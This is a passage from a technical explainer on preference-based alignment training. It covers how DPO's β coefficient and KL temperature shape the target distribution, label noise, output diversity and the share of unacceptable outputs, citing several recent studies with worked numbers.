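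Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this third option using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Their method can give different answers to overlapping groups, such as those defined by age or expertise. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one distribution for everybody. Serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12, which was better for that group than following the population's overall preference.

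The result differed for six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model rated while playing various personas. Two of the answers were factually wrong, and a uniform distribution put a third of the probability on them. The uniform distribution's worst-group distortion was 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group-based method.

The case against matching is strongest when the minority choice is a mistake. If 20% of raters choose an answer with the wrong drug dose, a model that matches their proportions gives that dose to one user in five. Minority choices are often mistakes in arithmetic, code and safety too. A low β is better for such questions if most raters are right. If most are wrong, a low β makes the error nearly certain, and the developer needs better labels or an automatic check.

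Xiao and colleagues accept much of this, since they ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer. Matching suits requests such as suggesting a drink, where any popular answer will do and variety is useful. On contested political questions, it lets minority views appear in some replies, but the proportions are those of the raters, who may not resemble the public. Matching also shows each user only one view, chosen at random, so a reply that sets out the main positions and how common they are would inform users better.

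Matching may reproduce the wrong proportions when the goal is to simulate a survey. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that the answers people prefer from an AI may differ from those they would give themselves. In their experiments, human-written responses became less probable under the model as training gave preferences more weight. A survey simulation should therefore learn from people's own answers.

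A single training run usually includes both factual questions and matters of taste. Since r and β affect the target only through the ratio r/β, a developer can keep one β and scale up the rewards on factual prompts, which sharpens the target on those prompts and leaves it unchanged on the others.

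## What does the β of direct preference optimization control?

To train a model on people's choices, developers usually fit a reward model to the choices, then use reinforcement learning to optimise the KL-regularised objective with that reward. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and co-workers proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the choices in a single stage, without a separate reward model. The DPO loss contains one coefficient, which most papers write as β and describe as the strength of the KL penalty. This coefficient equals the temperature β only if the choice noise s is 1, so it is written as b here.

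### From the target to the loss

The derivation starts from the target distribution and works backwards to the reward. Solving log p_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(p_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

The reward of an output is therefore β times the change in its log-probability, plus a constant. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible text, but Z is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Let w be the reply that a rater chose and l the one that the rater rejected. Then

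r(w) − r(l) = β·Δ, with Δ = log(p_β(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(p_β(l)/π_ref(l)).

The margin Δ is the number of nats by which the log-odds of w over l differ from those in the reference. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(w over l) = σ((r(w) − r(l))/s) = σ(b·Δ), with b = β/s.

DPO puts the model in training in place of the unknown target and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

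L = −log σ(b·Δ).

Most derivations set s to 1, which makes b equal to β. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) keeps s in the formula and points out that the choices depend only on β/s.

In the earlier example, raters prefer reply C to reply A in 88% of comparisons. The log-odds are 2, so the loss is lowest when b·Δ = 2. At b = 0.5, the margin Δ is 4 nats, and the model gives C about four times as often as A, although the reference gives A 14 times as often as C. At b = 0.25, the margin is 8 nats, and the model gives C about 200 times as often as A.

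A developer can reach b = 0.25 either by halving the penalty from β = 0.5 or by keeping β at 0.5 and doubling the assumed rater noise, s, from 1 to 2. With s = 2, an 88% majority reflects a reward gap of 4 instead of 2, and the larger gap justifies the larger margin. Both choices lead to identical training and the same model. A developer who finds a better b by search therefore can't tell whether the penalty or the assumed noise was wrong before.

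### Do DPO and RLHF aim for the same model?

The 88% in this example comes from many raters comparing the same two replies. If a share p of them choose w, the average loss is lowest at Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/b, which is the margin in the target. But preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever b is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) attributes DPO's tendency to become overconfident to this problem, following earlier work by Mohammad Azar and co-workers. Using a neural network limits this growth somewhat, because widening the margin on one pair also affects similar pairs, some of which have the opposite label.

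Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, compare the two methods pair by pair. If the reference favours l strongly enough, the RLHF target still does too, even though people prefer w, as with replies A and C at β = 1. DPO, given a single label for C over A, keeps raising C until it passes A. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

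log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β

for every pair in the data. For C and A, this requires β to be below 0.76.

We think the condition is better understood as a test of whether the two optima favour the same reply. With one label per pair, DPO has no finite optimum even when the condition holds, so it can't match RLHF's finite optimum. With many labels per pair that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF target even when the condition fails.

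Yang and colleagues also describe how training can stall. Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 50 nats, β is 0.1, and training has shifted the log-probability difference by 30 nats toward the preferred response. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05 and the gradient to about a tenth of its initial size, yet the model still favours the dispreferred response by 20 nats.

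They found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The units of the reward probably explain part of this figure. The average reward gap shifted the log-odds by only 0.2 nats, which implies a gap of 0.02. If s were 1, raters would pick the better reply just 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably on a much smaller scale than the labels imply. A gap of 2 would shift the log-odds by 20 nats. But the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47 nats, so if they were roughly normally distributed, the condition would still fail for about 30% of pairs. Much of that spread may arise because longer replies are less probable, so the condition can fail without any real misalignment.

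A bad reference seems to hurt DPO. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on rejected replies from 20–40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges whether an answer beats a baseline model's, the DPO models won 15–17% of comparisons after a correction for length. The researchers' own variant, which adds to the RLHF objective a bonus for favouring chosen replies, won 24–28%. With the original reference and a different judge, the difference was much smaller, at 26.6% against 25.1%.

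### A smaller b also weakens the gradient

Since a single label sets no finite margin, the margin that a model reaches depends on when training stops, and this too depends on b. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dΔ = −b·σ(−b·Δ).

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so Δ is 0 and the slope is −b/2. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, dividing b by ten divides the first update by ten. When Kruzhilov trained the language model Qwen3-4B with values of b across a twentyfold range, the first gradients were proportional to b to within about 2%.

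To describe the end of training, Kruzhilov uses a stopping tolerance, τ. Updates on a pair become negligible once the size of the slope falls below τ, which stands for the combined effect of random noise in the gradients, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting b·σ(−b·Δ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/b)·log(b/τ − 1).

If b is at most 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start, and the model barely moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, lowering b makes the slope start smaller but fade more slowly as the margin grows. The margin is greatest when log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = b/τ − 1, which gives v ≈ 3.6, or b ≈ 4.6τ. At much larger b, the margin shrinks roughly as log(b/τ)/b.

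Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B with SGD on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, at a fixed learning rate. The last column of the table shows the formula's results with τ = 0.0006, the value implied by the location of the peak.

| b | KL from the reference (nats per token) | Mean margin (nats) | Margin from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
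| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 398 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 174 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The KL divergence rose from 0.54 nats per token at b = 0.01 to 0.83 at b = 0.002, consistent with the usual rule that a smaller coefficient moves the model further, but it was only 0.04 at b = 0.0005. The formula predicts the shape of the curve correctly but overestimates its height. From b = 0.002 to b = 0.075, the measured mean is about 30% of the predicted margin, which is for a single pair trained until it stops improving. Training still has some effect in the dead zone, where the model moved 0.35 nats per token at b = 0.001. Because τ comes from the same sweep, the agreement on the location of the peak is not an independent test of the formula.

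To the right of the peak, the usual rule works well. Between b = 0.005 and b = 0.3, the product of b and the KL divergence stays between 0.003 and 0.006, so the divergence is roughly proportional to 1/b.

Most developers use Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels any factor common to all the gradients, including b. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's formula, normally 10⁻⁸, dominates the average. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training, this constant halves the updates at b ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and at b ≈ 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2. In runs with Adam on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference at b = 10⁻⁶ and below, and learned clearly at b = 10⁻³.

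In an ordinary run with Adam and b between 0.01 and 0.2, a smaller b should still move the model further if the run is long enough. While b·Δ is well below 1, σ(−b·Δ) is close to one half for every b, and Adam cancels the remaining factor of b in the gradient. Two short runs with different values of b may therefore end up about equally far from the reference. At b = 0.01, b starts to limit the margin Δ only when the margin reaches around 100 nats.

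### Equal losses, different models

The loss depends on b and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at b = 0.01 and a margin of 10 nats at b = 0.1 both give a loss of 0.31, although the first model has moved ten times as far in log-odds. A model with a margin of 100 nats at b = 0.001 has a loss of 0.64, close to the 0.69 of an untrained model. A developer who picks b by validation loss will therefore tend to pick a large b, even if models trained with a small b separate good replies from bad ones more strongly.

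Kruzhilov found pairs of real runs with this problem. On UltraFeedback, one run used b = 0.01 and another used b = 0.02 with half the learning rate. After six passes through the data, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar pair on HelpSteer3, the divergences differed by a factor of ten while the losses agreed to within 0.003. The losses don't always match this closely, and on a third dataset they differed by up to 0.03 early in training.

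The proposed fix is to subtract the loss of an untrained model, log 2, and divide by b:

L′ = (1/b)·log((1 + exp(−b·Δ))/2).

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which model is best. The slope becomes −σ(−b·Δ), which starts at −1/2 for every b. The dead zone and the peak therefore disappear, and the final margin always grows as b falls. The two models with a loss of 0.31 now have L′ values of −38 and −3.8. As b approaches zero, L′ approaches −Δ/2, which falls without limit as the margin widens. Kruzhilov found training less stable in this limit.

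The new loss makes b easier to interpret but is unlikely to produce better models. With SGD, it gives the same updates as the standard loss if the developer multiplies the learning rate by b. In eight pairs of runs matched this way, Kruzhilov found no significant difference between the two losses on AlpacaEval 2 or on IFEval, which tests instruction following. It is simpler to compare finished runs directly by their KL divergence, or to recompute every run's validation loss with the same coefficient.

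### Why text models use 0.1 and image models use thousands

Rafailov and co-workers used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. They trained with RMSprop, which also divides updates by recent gradient sizes, so their results would have shown little of β's effect on gradient size. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) still describes 0.1 as typical.

In 2023 Bram Wallace and co-workers adapted DPO to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They used coefficients of 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for its larger successor, SDXL. These coefficients are in different units from the 0.1. If the units were the same, KL penalties this large would keep the model very close to the reference.

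For text, Δ adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a reply. The exact probability of an image is impractical to compute, so diffusion DPO compares how well the trained model and the reference predict the noise in a partly noised image. The equivalent of Δ is a weighted sum of differences in squared error over 1,000 steps and over all the numbers that represent the image (4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.5). The training code samples one step at random and averages the squared error over those numbers instead of summing it. A difference of 0.001 in the average error corresponds to a difference of about 16 in the sum for that step and about 16,000 over all steps, before weighting. The coefficient has to make up for both the averaging and the missing steps. A coefficient of 2,000 turns a difference of 0.001 into 2, the same as b = 0.1 with a margin of 20 nats.

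Length normalisation has a similar but milder effect. SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference model, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of each reply. For two replies of 200 tokens each, averaging divides the difference by 200, so a coefficient of 0.1 would have to become 20 to have the same effect. Coefficients can therefore be compared only between losses that measure Δ in the same way.

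### Should b differ between examples?

A preference dataset may contain pairs in which one response makes a dangerous error, pairs that differ only in taste, and pairs with the wrong label. Standard DPO uses the same β for all of them. Several groups have let β vary, but they disagree about which pairs should get a larger value. One reason is that a larger β makes the gradient of the loss larger early in training and smaller later.

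| Margin Δ (nats) | Slope at b = 0.03 | Slope at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |

A pair with b = 0.3 counts ten times as much as one with b = 0.03 at the start of training, about the same at a margin of 10 nats, and roughly a fourteenth as much at 20 nats. Multiplying a pair's loss by a fixed weight would change how much it counts by the same factor at every margin. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that such weights can't reproduce the effect of a separate b for each pair. Adam doesn't remove the differences between pairs, because it cancels only a scale factor shared by all the gradients.

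Wu and colleagues treat a large β as the cautious choice. They trained small Pythia language models on about 170,000 dialogues in which the chosen and rejected replies were often similar in quality. They also made a version with wider quality gaps by replacing each rejected reply with one from a fine-tuned Pythia model. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. Raising β helped on the wide-gap pairs. The replacement also changed the source of the rejected replies, so the gap may not fully explain the difference.

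Their method, β-DPO, sets the coefficient for each batch of training pairs by

b_batch = b₀·[1 + α·(M̄ − M₀)].

Here M̄ is the batch average of b₀·Δ, an estimate of the reward gap, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α is between 0 and 1. With b₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose average is 0.4 above the running average gets b = 0.12. Wu and colleagues adjust b for each batch because they found that adjusting it for each pair could make training unstable. They also sample mostly pairs with typical gaps, to limit the influence of outliers. They report improvements of more than 10% on models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Rho notes that the formula can produce a negative b. With α = 1, this happens when a batch average is more than 1 below the running average, and training then pushes the model towards the rejected replies.

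Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) end up with the opposite allocation in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair, their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the log-odds of the chosen reply would change if b were slightly lower or higher. It does this by mixing the next-token scores of the model and the reference, which DPO already computes. If a lower b would raise the log-odds and a higher b would reduce them, the pair gets b/(1 + ε), where ε is a small constant. If the reverse is true, it gets b/(1 − ε). Otherwise b stays the same. The batch average of b then becomes the starting value for the next step.

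If the mixing applied to whole replies, the lower b would change the log-odds by exactly ε·Δ. The rule would then reduce b on pairs where the model had already moved towards the chosen reply and raise it where the model had moved the wrong way. The token-by-token estimate is less exact, but Lee and colleagues found the same tendency, with pairs that had smaller margins getting larger values of b. They argue that these confusing pairs need a stronger training signal.

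ε-DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. With a Mistral 7B model, it reached 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for ordinary DPO. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps.

He and colleagues choose every b before training starts. Three language models read each of 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback and rate, from 0 to 1, how large the difference between the replies is (m) and how confident they are that the label is right (c). The coefficient is then

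b = 0.03 + 0.27·m·c.

A clear factual error with m = c = 0.9 gets b ≈ 0.25, and a doubtful difference in style with m = 0.3 and c = 0.5 gets 0.07. To reduce the influence of prompt wording, each language model rates the pair under three prompts. The method takes the median for each model and averages the medians across models.

The results are weak evidence that varying b helps. The best version of SP²DPO beat DPO with a tuned b on two of four models, scoring 42.2% against 41.1% on Gemma-3-4B and 7.6% against 7.5% on Qwen3-4B. It lost on the other two, by 0.6 and 1.3 points. He et al. picked the best version of each method by its score on the same benchmark, and SP²DPO had more versions to pick from. The default version, which combines all three raters and all three prompts, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models for which they report it. Random values of b did worse still, so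 the ratings seem to contain some useful information.

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, increases b up to severalfold on batches where the model is uncertain and also adjusts b with a version of Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive KL controller. The two adjustments assume different effects of b. Chai raises b on uncertain batches because a larger b strengthens the gradient, and warns that a high b causes drift from the reference. Yet the controller raises b in response to drift. Raising b can reduce drift once margins are large enough for a higher b to weaken the gradient, but early in training it may increase drift.

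Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 pairs for 120 steps, with a single random seed. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those from β-DPO and ε-DPO about 91% of the time, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so about 64% of the time. On a set of safety prompts, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training only 30.5% of the time. The study is too small to settle which rule is best.

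The disagreement is partly about words. β-DPO, by Wu and colleagues, and SP²DPO, by He and colleagues, both give clear-cut pairs a larger b, but Wu's group wants the model to learn less from those pairs and He's group wants it to learn more. Rho leaves b alone and gives more weight to pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a reward model. This method beat β-DPO by about five percentage points on a summarisation task. Rho likens the extra weight to a low b, whereas Lee and colleagues use a high b to emphasise confusing pairs.

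The formula b = β/s gives a more principled way to decide. Varying β from pair to pair leads to contradictions when several pairs share a prompt. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.1 for the pairs A–B and B–C. The target margin for each pair is then 10 nats, so the margin between A and C must be 20. If β is 0.2 for the pair A–C, its target margin is 10, and no model can match all three targets. Varying s causes no such conflict, because the target distribution stays the same for every pair.

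On this view, b should be smaller where labels are less reliable than the reward gap alone suggests, for example on technical questions that raters struggle to judge. The size of the gap is no reason to change b, since the Bradley–Terry model already predicts more agreement when the gap is wide. SP²DPO's confidence rating fits this reasoning, but its rating of the size of the difference does not. The margins that β-DPO and ε-DPO rely on are a poor measure of label noise, because a margin can be small when the label is wrong, when the replies are equally good, or when the model hasn't learned the pair yet. Collecting several labels for some pairs would measure the noise more directly.

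## How does the temperature affect diversity and the share of bad outputs?

Lowering β makes bad outputs rarer, which follows directly from the target distribution. Developers often find that it also makes the good outputs more alike. This is harder to explain, because under the simplest kind of reward the target keeps all the variety that the reference had among its good outputs.

### The share of unacceptable outputs

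Suppose an automatic check gives acceptable outputs a reward of 1 and unacceptable ones 0. Let A₁ and A₀ be their shares in the reference, and write λ for 1/β. The target multiplies the weight of every acceptable output by e^λ and leaves the others unchanged. The acceptable outputs then have a total weight of A₁e^λ, out of A₀ + A₁e^λ for all outputs, so the acceptable share of the target is

μ = A₁e^λ / (A₀ + A₁e^λ).

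Dymetman solves this for λ to find the temperature that a given share requires:

1/β = λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log(A₀/A₁).

For a 90% target, this gives β ≈ 0.23 when the reference is right 10% of the time and β ≈ 0.45 when it is right half the time, the same figures as earlier.

Safety training usually starts from a better reference and has a stricter goal. Suppose the reference gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests, and the developer wants to cut this to 0.01%. The odds of an acceptable reply must rise from 99:1 to 9,999:1, a factor of 101, so λ ≈ 4.6 and β ≈ 0.22. The table shows the share of unacceptable outputs in the target distribution for three references.

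| β | Reference fails 90% of the time | Reference fails 50% | Reference fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 27% | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 0.67% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.005% | 0.00005% |

At β = 1, a model that matched its target exactly would still give 3,700 harmful replies per million requests. Better optimisation can't remove them, because they are part of the target. Reducing their number requires a lower β or a larger penalty for harm. Once failures are rare, cutting the rate by another factor of ten requires raising λ by only log 10 ≈ 2.3, so a failure rate of 0.001% needs β ≈ 0.14.

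The KL divergence is a poor guide to this kind of progress. Dymetman shows that reaching an acceptable share μ costs

μ·log(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/A₀)

nats. Going from 10% right to 90% right costs 1.76 nats, while cutting harmful replies from 1% to 0.01% costs less than 0.01, although the two need almost the same β. A developer who monitors only the average divergence could easily miss whether the second change had happened. The formula also counts only the failures that the check detects, and harmful replies that it passes become slightly more common as β falls.

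### The limit of low temperature

In the limit as β approaches zero, only the acceptable outputs remain, in the reference's proportions. Dymetman calls this distribution the filtered model. Of all the distributions that never fail, it is the closest to the reference. To see this, note that the reference gives each acceptable output A₁ times its probability under the filtered model. For any q that never fails, therefore,

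KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered) + log(1/A₁),

and the right side is smallest when q is the filtered model. The largest difference between the probabilities that the target and the filtered model give to any event is exactly the target's unacceptable share. At β = 0.1, even with a reference that fails 90% of the time, this difference is 0.04 percentage points.

All the variety among acceptable outputs remains in this limit, and each becomes more probable than in the reference by a factor of 1/A₁. A model that matched its target would therefore be at least as likely as the reference to solve any given problem, however many attempts each had.

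Real models often do worse. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested it on 200 other problems and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55.3% | 86.5% |
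| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

Without a KL penalty, training made single attempts much more reliable, but the model solved 11 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. The penalty prevented that loss but also most of the gain in reliability.

The run at β = 0.1 was also far from its target. At that temperature, the odds of a correct proof should rise by a factor of 22,000, so if the reference proves a theorem once in 256 attempts, the model should prove it about 99% of the time. Its pass@1 would then be over 80%, but it was 61%. Some shortfall is natural on unseen problems after only 200 training steps, but this one is too large for us to infer much about the model from its target.

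### When a model cannot represent the target

Dymetman's explanation for the loss of variety starts from the fact that training can't reach every distribution. With a 0/1 reward, a model's score on the KL-regularised objective is its share of acceptable outputs minus β times its divergence from the reference. Take five outputs with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are acceptable. Suppose training can reach only two distributions. One is acceptable 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among the acceptable outputs. The other is acceptable 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third output. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the concentrated one scores higher once β falls below 0.05/0.78 ≈ 0.064. In general, if β is low enough, the distribution with the larger acceptable share scores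 higher, however much variety it loses.

Concentrated distributions are also easier to learn. A language model only has to give each token in one correct answer a high probability to repeat that answer. Reproducing the filtered model is harder because the language model has to adjust every token's reference probability according to how much that token changes the chance of a correct ending. It therefore has to predict, partway through an answer, whether each possible continuation will succeed. For some correctness checks, no model that writes one token at a time can do this exactly.

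Dymetman tested the argument on a problem small enough to compute exactly. An output consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is acceptable if the first and last are the same. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, and the reference produces one of them about 35% of the time. The model being trained is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when choosing the third.

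| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives 49% of its probability to six sequences that the trained model almost never produces at β = 0.2. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random references and found the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the trained models produced acceptable outputs 99.6% of the time and had an average entropy of 0.23 nats.

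The limits of a bigram model explain why the number of outputs falls to three, but not why it falls to one. A bigram model that never fails can produce at most three sequences, because each middle token must always lead to the same last token and therefore must always follow the same first token. One such model picks the first token at random and repeats it twice. With the right probabilities for the first token, its divergence from the reference is about 1.7 nats, compared with at least 2 for a model that always writes 000. The three-output model therefore scores higher at every β, but gradient ascent didn't find it.

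Dymetman observed a similar failure in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. At low β, the steep early gain from producing acceptable outputs pushed the model towards a few of them before it came near the target. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate temperature made the collapse much milder. So a low β can cause collapse by favouring concentrated models when the target can't be represented exactly, and by steering training towards a few outputs even when it can.

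More varied bigram models produce bad outputs much more often. The one with the smallest KL divergence from the filtered model to the bigram model produces acceptable outputs only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference.

### When the target itself is narrow

So far, we have assumed that all acceptable outputs have the same reward. Reward models usually give each output a slightly different score, so a low β narrows the target distribution itself. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally probable under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A perfectly trained model would practically never produce the lower-reward output,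 even if it were nearly as good.

They also object that the odds between two outputs with equal rewards stay the same as in the reference model, so lowering β never makes a correct answer more likely relative to a more common one with the same reward.

The target distribution can make a rarer output more probable than a common one only if the rarer output has a higher reward. In one simulation, the common output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The target makes them equally probable when the temperature β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common output at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. The target keeps the odds between them within 3:1 only if β is between 0.08 and 0.31.

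GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse naturally results from optimising the objective correctly. Kruszewski and colleagues consider the filtered model a sound target and blame the collapse on how training approximates it. The two groups partly disagree about what diversity means. GX-Chen's group wants all good outputs to be about equally likely, while Kruszewski's wants to keep good outputs in the same proportions as in the reference model.

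The theorem-proving results support Kruszewski et al., because when all correct proofs have equal rewards, the target can't make a solvable problem harder to solve. For graded rewards, GX-Chen et al. are right that the target alone can eliminate good outputs.

### Raising the reward of rare good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the target covers all good outputs equally. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch of samples, it takes as its anchor z the good output with the highest reference probability. Each good output y then gets the reward

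r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

while outputs below the threshold keep their own. Substituting this reward into the formula for the target gives every good output the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1·log 20 ≈ 0.30, and the target makes them equally likely.

In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-3B was trained to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and were correct as often as the ordinary runs. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the reference model. The target distribution gives 1 a higher probability than 2 at every β, so it can't explain the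 runs that settled on 2.

The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. On creative requests, a model trained with MARA gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt on average, compared with 3.88 for a model trained by the same algorithm without MARA and 4.01 for the model before training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could be due to chance. A version with a different KL penalty reached 4.62, but the model before training was still the most varied by a measure based on meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for generating molecules.

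Giving every good text equal probability is a questionable goal when outputs are long. Far more correct answers are long and rambling than short, so a distribution that weighted them all equally would produce mostly rambling answers. MARA adjusts rewards only for answers the model produces in training, which probably limits this effect.

### Common answers gain faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) look for the cause in the course of training instead of its end point. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, they analyse a simple model that has one adjustable score per output and follows the exact gradient of the mean reward, with no KL penalty. The log-odds of output i over output j then change at the rate

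p_i·(r_i − m) − p_j·(r_j − m),

where p_i and p_j are the current probabilities and m is the mean reward. If both outputs are correct, this equals (p_i − p_j)·(1 − m). The more common answer gains on the other simply because it is more common.

Suppose a model starts with two correct answers, at probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and one wrong answer at 0.7. Solving Sinha and colleagues' equations for this case gives the following odds.

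| Share of wrong answers | Odds between the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 2:1 |
| 10% | 5:1 |
| 1% | 14:1 |
| 0.1% | 43:1 |

The odds keep rising without limit, but more slowly as the wrong answers disappear. Under the KL-regularised target, they would be 2:1 at every β.

A KL penalty can counteract the collapse, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable regardless of KL regularisation. The penalty in effect subtracts β·log(p_i/π_ref(i)) from the reward of each output. An answer whose probability has grown beyond its target share therefore gets a lower reward than competing answers, and in this simple model training can settle only at the target. But the correction is proportional to β. At β = 0.001 it is tiny compared with a reward of 1, and training may end long before it has much effect.

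One of their experiments supports this reading. In a small grid, 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. The maximum-entropy target gives the first outcome a probability of 35/42, or 83%, at every temperature. A model trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached the first outcome nearly 100% of the time, so it lost more variety than its target required.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by its outcome's frequency in the current group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, each sample of the first gets a reward of 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 and each sample of the second gets 1/0.25 = 4. Training then converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

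This remedy was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model gives as many different explanations of some evidence as it can. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of valid explanations found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. These are the largest gains in diversity among the remedies discussed here.

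On one of the drug-design tasks, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while their REINVENT baseline found about one. That baseline was unusually weak. It had not found a hundred such molecules after 5,000 evaluations, whereas in GX-Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments on the same task, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first hundred.

Inverse probability scaling only works when outcomes can repeat. If 16 long answers all differ in wording, each has a frequency of 1/16 and gets the same factor, so the scaling has no effect. To use it on such answers, a developer would need a rule for deciding which texts count as the same answer.

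Proportional probabilities can also leave many bad outputs if bad outputs receive partial credit. If ten good outputs are worth 1 each and a thousand poor ones are worth 0.1 each, the good ones together get only 9% of the probability.

### Other divergences

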